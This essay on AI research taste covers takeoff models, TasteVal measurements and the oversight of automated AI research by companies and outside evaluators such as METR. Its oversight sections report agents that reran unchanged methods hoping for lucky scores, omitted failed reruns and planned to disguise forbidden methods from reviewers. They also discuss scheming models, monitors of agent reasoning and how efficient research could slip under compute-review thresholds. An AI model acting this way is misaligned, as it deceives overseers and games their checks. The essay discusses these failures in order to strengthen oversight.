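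The AI Futures Model measures taste on a human scale. It originally set the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times that of the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplied taste by about 1.5. In the model, an AI system gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute (training compute multiplied by *S*) doubles, so its taste grows as a power of effective compute.

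Suppose that coding is fully automated and the company buys no more processors, so that *X* and training compute stay fixed. Taste is then proportional to *S*^*m*, where *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of *S*. Substituting this into the growth law and dividing by *S* gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=k\,S^{\,m-\beta}$$

where *k* is a constant. If *m* is larger than *β*, growth speeds up as the software improves, and each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*m*) times as long as the one before. This is the taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone is enough to keep shortening the doublings.

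For example, suppose *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If *m* is 0.4, each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, and ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take 7.0 years. If *m* is 0.6, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, and the same gain takes 3.7 years. The eleventh doubling would take a year in the slower case and three months in the faster one.

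Companies with *m* slightly above and slightly below the threshold *β* would therefore look almost the same for years. Taken literally, the faster case reaches infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years, which is impossible, so the full model also includes limits on software and taste. Nobody knows whether the human scale still works far beyond the best people. On that scale, being nine standard deviations above the median would mean getting about 45 times as much from each experiment as an ordinary researcher does.

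### What TasteVal's rate does to the forecast

The developers had to guess how quickly AI taste improves, partly from how fast AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other tasks. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 38% of simulations produced a taste-only singularity. TasteVal offers a measurement that could replace the guess.

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in ECI. They put this rate into the AI Futures Model in place of Kokotajlo's setting of about 8 points and ran 10,000 simulations.

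| | Kokotajlo's setting | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for taste to double | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means a system that exceeds the best people at almost every mental task, by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations and list three assumptions:

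1. Taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as the forecast runs.
2. The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as problem selection, improve just as fast.
3. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 are right for everything else in the model.

They also assume that taste improves as fast in a leading company's research as it does on TasteVal's small problems.

The first assumption is uncertain because the measured rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points that includes the setting Kokotajlo already used. A rough calculation shows how much the imprecision matters. About half of Kokotajlo's simulations had *m* above *β*, so suppose his setting makes the two equal, at 0.5. The value of *m* then changes in proportion to the rate. As before, the first doubling takes six months.

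| ECI points for taste to double | *m* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.7 (TasteVal before December 2025) | 0.25 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 8.8 (slow end of the interval) | 0.45 | 1.03 | 5.8 years |
| 8 (Kokotajlo's setting) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 4.6 (TasteVal's estimate) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.0 years |
| 3.1 (fast end of the interval) | 1.29 | 0.58 | 1.2 years |

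TasteVal's results are thus compatible with a takeoff a little slower than Kokotajlo expected, and with one four times as fast.

It is also unclear how to convert a TasteVal multiplier into the AI Futures Model's measure of taste. A multiplier of 2 doubles the pace of research on the same hardware, which would count as a full doubling of taste. At a large company, though, better taste may be equivalent to having more processors rather than to waiting less for results. By default, doubling experiment compute in the model raises throughput by at most 57%, because extra processors bring diminishing returns. If better taste brought the same diminishing returns, taste would take about 7 points to double, and most of the difference from Kokotajlo's setting would disappear.

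The assumption about unmeasured parts of taste has the least support. Models have improved quickly at designing small experiments, but two of the leading models scored near chance when Baig and colleagues tested how well they judge safety proposals.

### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

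$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}}\times\;\varepsilon\;\times\;6.5\;>\;1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The economists estimate that efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when its effective compute rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The unknown, *ε*, is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point. With a return of 1, *ε* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

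For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The economists estimate that each additional point in a model's score currently raises productivity by about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to ln(4)/16, or 0.087 per point. The economists think the staff's estimate was too high, so the true figure is probably lower, though they expect it to rise as models improve.

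This result depends heavily on the return to research. The economists assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year but also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. With tenfold growth, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% they estimate. But research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

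The economists leave research taste to future work, and Jaffe and Sherburn add it. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiment compute ln(2)/4.6, or 15.1%, more productive. In a fully automated company that spends a share *s*_E of its research budget on experiments and a share *s*_K on running AI researchers, the condition becomes

$$0.151\,s_E+\gamma\,s_K>0.154$$

where *γ* measures how much more work each AI researcher does per ECI point. The economists put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. With *γ* at 0.2 and the budget split evenly, the left side is 0.176 and progress sustains itself. If a third of the budget still goes to people and the rest is split evenly, the left side falls to 0.117 and it doesn't. Salaries may well take that much. The economists cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

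Taste alone falls just short of the threshold in this model, because even a company that spent everything on experiments would reach only 0.151. Yet the same rate of improvement produced a taste-only singularity in 88% of the AI Futures simulations. Expressing both models in terms of *m* and *β* shows why they differ. A return to research of 1 corresponds to a *β* of 1, and TasteVal's rate corresponds to an *m* of 0.151 × 6.5, or 0.98. At Kokotajlo's setting, *m* would be about 0.56, yet it exceeded *β* in half of his simulations. If both models convert ECI points into effective compute in about the same way, the typical *β* in those simulations must be near 0.56.

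The takeoff models differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly improvements get harder to find. More precise measurements of taste won't settle that. It would help more if AI companies published how fast their algorithms have improved and their research budgets have grown.

### If taste has to be learned from results

In the AI Futures Model, a system's taste rises automatically with its effective compute, so a company that makes its software more efficient gets better taste at once, even without running more experiments. The forecast changes a great deal if taste is instead, as Sourbut describes it, a stock of lessons that come from results and go out of date.

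If taste depends only on this stock, then with a fixed number of experiments a year, the stock levels off and taste stops improving. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(−*β*), so with *β* at 0.5, each doubling of *S* takes 1.41 times as long as the last. Under this assumption, improvements in taste alone can't produce a singularity, however good the first automated researchers are.

Taste could also depend on both general capability and results. If half of its growth has to come from results, *m* is halved. The table uses TasteVal's rate and the same six-month first doubling.

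| What taste depends on | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute only | 0.77 | 2.0 years |
| Half on effective compute, half on results | 1.05 | 6.2 years |
| Results only | 1.41 | 37 years |

With these numbers, taste alone can't drive an acceleration once results account for more than about 43% of it.

The bottom row overstates the delay, because companies will keep buying processors. The economists cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of experiments tripled each year and taste rose in proportion, research effort would grow ninefold a year. With a *β* of 1, software efficiency would eventually grow ninefold a year too, compared with threefold if taste stayed the same. Progress would be very fast but steady, and its pace would depend on how quickly companies could build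 and power new data centres.

A system could also learn more from each result as it became more capable. Let the number of lessons per result grow as *S*^*n*. If lessons go out of date at a constant rate, *n* simply takes the place of *m*, and progress accelerates when *n* is larger than *β*. But rapid progress probably makes old lessons obsolete sooner. If they expire in proportion to the growth rate *g*, taste is proportional to *S*^*n*/*g*, and the growth law gives

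$$g\;\propto\;S^{-\beta}\,\frac{S^{n}}{g}\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\;\propto\;S^{(n-\beta)/2}$$

Progress still accelerates when *n* exceeds *β*, but only half as strongly. With *n* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 93%. A researcher with excellent taste needs fewer experiments for each advance, and so learns fewer lessons before that advance makes earlier lessons useless.

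TasteVal can't show which of these versions is right. The models' skill came from training, which favours the idea that taste follows general capability. But as taste and ECI scores rose, companies were also running more experiments and collecting more training data. If the supply of results stopped growing, taste could stop improving with capability.

Some parts of research taste probably depend more on costly experiments than others. Skill at designing small experiments seems to improve with general capability. Knowing which methods will work in the largest training runs probably requires results from such runs. For example, small tests misled researchers about how to divide computing power between model size and data. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback works for large language models but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested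 it only on models of that size might have dropped it. A forecast that applies TasteVal's rate to every part of taste is therefore probably too fast, though by how much depends on how often a company has to make choices that only a large run can inform.

### Waiting, and working in parallel

Better software speeds up research only after a company has trained a new model with it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity by a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. More efficient software can shorten training, but testing the model and learning what it is good at also take time. In 2026, the AI Futures team added training runs to its takeoff model, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

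A company with millions of AI researchers could try to avoid waiting by doing more research in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models exaggerate how well this works. Two teams that do the same research produce one set of ideas, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

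AI research is also hard to parallelize. Each training run is a long chain of calculations in which later steps need the results of earlier ones, so more processors allow more runs but don't make each run much shorter. Researchers working in parallel also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that help with this, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

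Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the capacity to use them together. In the notation of the AI Futures Model, suppose that the number of researchers grows in proportion to *S* and that the capacity to use them grows as *S*^*p*:

- If *p* is at least 1, capacity keeps up and the usual forecasts hold.
- If *p* is between *β* and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
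- If *p* equals *β*, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody has measured *p*. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate work. The experiments with small teams of agents suggest that duplication can start even at that size, since sharing results without assigning different roles sometimes made the teams' code slower.

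Trammell treats better taste as a way for AI to speed up research without adding researchers. Better taste also eases the limits on parallel work, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer rounds of them to get the same result, which is what TasteVal measures. But copies of one model share its mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

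## What does this imply for oversight of automated research?

When an automated researcher chooses what to study, its overseers have to judge those choices, often in areas where it has seen more results than they have. What they can check depends on how the system acquired its taste. If it learned from people's approval, the overseers' approval of its next proposal is weak evidence that the proposal is good. A system that learned from the results of experiments may choose better than its overseers can, for reasons they can't follow.

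### Taste trained on approval

Suppose a model writes 200 research proposals, of which 100 are sound, 80 have an obvious flaw and 20 have a subtle one. Reviewers accept every sound proposal and catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 20% of the subtle ones. The company trains the model until its proposals have the same mix as the accepted ones, then repeats the process.

| | Flawed proposals | Proposals rejected | Share of flawed proposals caught |
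|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 38% | 76% |
| After one round | 19% | 8% | 43% |
| After two rounds | 12% | 3% | 24% |

The proposals improve, but nearly all the remaining flaws are of the kind reviewers miss, so someone who watched only the rejection rate would think the problem had almost disappeared.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026) gives this as one reason to expect trouble when AI agents take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The paper assumes that the agents are not sabotaging anything. They can still make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. They may also write more than reviewers can read carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.

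Copies of one model also tend to make related mistakes, which matters when combining their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, they would have reached the same result even for a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 17%.

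To find out whether a system has learned to please its judges, an overseer needs evidence that the judges didn't supply. One source is a test that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), in which people put subtle mistakes into research and see whether AI tools help others find mistakes they would otherwise miss. But this test covers only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of. The overseer should therefore also have teams carry out a random sample of the accepted projects and count how many fail because of a flaw. This means that a company that trains taste on approval to save money still has to pay for experiments to learn whether the training worked. Estimating a 12% failure rate to within five percentage points takes about 160 projects.

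### Taste trained on results

A system that learned from results may be right without being able to give a convincing reason. The same was true of the neonatal nurses who detected infections early, and their colleagues could trust them because blood tests later proved them right. An overseer of such a system needs a similar record of predictions checked against results. Before each project, the system would forecast the findings and give its confidence, and someone else would store the forecast where the system can't change it. The most informative cases are those where the system and human experts disagree.

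Carlsmith calls this kind of checking process-focused. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still look at its authors' reputations and who reviewed it. Carlsmith suggests training an AI system on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the results to judge how far to trust it on the hardest problems, which nobody can check.

A good track record supports only limited conclusions. If 300 recommendations all turn out well, an overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for recommendations like those 300. The record also depends on how people measured the results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to predict the outcomes of honesty tests. If those tests don't reliably measure honesty, skill at predicting their outcomes won't help the system design a better test.

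Explanations are still useful if the overseer treats them as predictions. If the system's explanation is that a training method will work because it removes a particular kind of error, researchers can check whether the method reduces that error. If the method works but the error doesn't shrink, that suggests the explanation was wrong, even though the recommendation was good.

Most systems probably learn from both kinds of feedback, so an overseer needs to know what a company rewarded during training and for which kinds of decision. Companies seldom publish this in detail.

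### Safety problems that agents can measure

Researchers can get results on some safety problems within an hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such problems. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure instead of doing what the user wants).

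Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and earlier results, propose a training method and train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes. It then received a combined score from three to five public benchmarks. A method could score above zero only if it improved the model's results on every benchmark, and the researchers rejected the method if the model became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

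The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with sycophancy lowest and reward hacking highest. On all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise, as one would expect if each benchmark is a proxy with its own errors.

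Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%. But the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

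In another experiment, more relevant to research taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so a human's starting idea seems to add little once someone has chosen the failure and the benchmarks. But people had made those choices for every run, so the experiment did not test whether agents could decide which failures deserve attention.

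Several other questions remain open:

- Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.
- Nobody tested whether the gains last after the model goes through extensive further training on other tasks.
- The methods may have damaged abilities that the researchers didn't measure.
- Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each attempt would then take much longer, and safety research could fall behind research on capabilities.

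The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for using one model to align a stronger one, but Sonnet was optimising for the same ten failures that the researchers measured, while Anthropic's own training has to prevent many others.

### Questions about systems that don't exist yet

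Carlsmith divides research into three groups according to how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. The second is normal science, in which experiments or proofs help settle disputes. General relativity belongs in this group because astronomers could test it, even though it was abstract. The third is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. One example is judging whether a safety plan would work on a system far more capable than any that exists.

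A system can't learn to judge such questions from their outcomes, because there are none yet. It can learn from people's approval, or from easier questions in the hope that the skill transfers. Approval is a weak guide here, because safety researchers often disagreed even about the experiment proposals that Baig and colleagues showed them.

Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds of research and using them to help with the third. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on evaluation methods. For example, a company could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the model to try to reproduce those results, which would show whether people can get reliable answers on a subject they can't judge themselves. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve such problems, because they want AI to do biology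 and business strategy.

The first of three main objections to this plan is that a method that works on string theory may fail on questions about future AI, and nobody can measure that failure directly. Bowkis and colleagues add that science usually recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose it, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible aether. But a company that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith accepts that the stakes differ, since a company can usually repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment.

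The second objection is that people can't easily check whether a system has missed a gap in a safety plan, though they can often check whether a gap it reports is real. Planting gaps in plans would help them estimate how often the system misses the kinds they already know about.

Third, there may not be enough time. A company could automate its capabilities research first and build dangerous systems before anyone has learned to evaluate the conceptual work. Carlsmith shares this worry and considers it a strong reason to hold back capabilities development.

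The plan is most convincing for small steps. A forecast about the next model's failures is conceptual when someone makes it, but it can be tested a few months later. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster this way on earlier generations of models. The forecaster would learn slowly, because even a strong cue takes about 16 cases to detect by the rule of thumb used for human careers. If each generation counts as one case and a company releases four a year, that would take four years. The forecaster would also learn only about changes as small as those between past generations.

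### What experiment records show

An overseer can also learn what automated researchers are studying from the code, measurements and other records of their experiments. In Chen and colleagues' project, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and the software prevented later changes. A monitor rejected the method if the paper and the code differed. This prevents an agent from inventing a justification afterwards, but an agent can still omit failed reruns, as the agents in Epoch AI's study did.

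Chen and colleagues also had an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents planned to disguise a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

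Records of computing time alone are less informative, because a project to detect deception and one to make a model better at deceiving could both appear as 3,000 hours of processor time. The overseer also needs the code, the stated purpose and the results, and should rerun a few experiments to check that the descriptions are accurate.

Better taste weakens this evidence. Suppose an overseer reviews every project that uses more than 10,000 hours of processor time. On TasteVal's small problems, the efficiency of the best models has recently doubled every three months. If researchers' efficiency grew at that rate, a project that now takes 10,000 hours would take only 625 a year later. If the company's stock of processors also grew 3.3-fold, the project's share of the total would fall to about a fiftieth of what it was. The overseer could lower the threshold to 625 hours and still review the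 project, but would then also have to review a great deal of routine work.

The same thing could happen in a biology laboratory. The Ginkgo project used 480 plates. A system that needed a sixth as many experiments would use 80 plates, which would be easier to overlook among a laboratory's ordinary orders.

Overseers would still have some evidence of automated research if AI systems ran fewer experiments. A system that replaces experiments with more thinking still uses processors, though overseers would have to read its reasoning to know what it was working on. Companies will also probably keep testing important methods in very large training runs, which are hard to hide. And if taste in some field can be learned only from the results of costly experiments, overseers can watch who holds those results and which models train on them. They would have to start early, because a trained model can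 be copied to another site without repeating the experiments.

### Can people keep their own judgment?

All of these checks depend on people who can tell a good research decision from a bad one. Those people learned by running projects, and many of them are now handing that work to AI. One employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These two remarks don't show how common such experiences are or whether anyone's judgment has declined.

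In the model that treats taste as a stock of lessons, someone who stops learning loses half of that stock in a year, at the rate assumed for frontier training runs. Experience from before automation would therefore not stay useful for long in AI research.

People can still learn while directing agents, since someone who supervises 20 agents could see many more results than someone who runs a single project. But a supervisor who reads each result in a summary may find it plausible and never discover that they would have predicted something else.

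Supervisors could avoid this by writing down a forecast before they open each result, as US weapons designers did before each test. At one forecast per working day, a supervisor would have 44 cases in about nine weeks, enough to detect a cue with a correlation of 0.3. They could also score their forecasts to see whether their judgment was getting worse.

Forecasting results mainly exercises experimental taste. To keep people able to choose problems as well, a laboratory could let them select a small share of its projects, at random times and without seeing the AI system's ranking. Comparing these projects with the rest would show whether people still add anything. Junior researchers should run some projects from start to finish, including ones that fail, because they have no earlier experience to draw on.

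The laboratory should also record what a finished paper leaves out: which options people and agents considered, why they rejected some, what they expected, and when they decided to stop. A newcomer could use these records to practise making a decision before reading what happened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began to get some of the necessary access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in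 narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed tasks for embedded evaluators: verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. The list does not include choosing research directions, but evaluators may still see a good deal of how the company sets its research agenda. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to follow the decisions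 that govern how models are built, but that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

METR's first findings show both the value of this access and its limits. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher overall figure as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

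METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The same reason would apply to almost any detailed account of which research directions a company finds promising, so the public may learn little about those directions even if evaluators see everything.

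SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. The terms announced in October partly answer this objection by letting METR publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but METR can't order the company to stop a project.

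Evaluators overseeing research directions would have to examine how much computing each area gets, which proposals the company's models ranked highest, which of those rankings people overruled, and how the projects turned out. They would also need a way to test the models' choices, such as a budget to carry out a few of the rejected proposals. Some would need recent experience running research themselves, which will be harder to find as AI takes over more projects.
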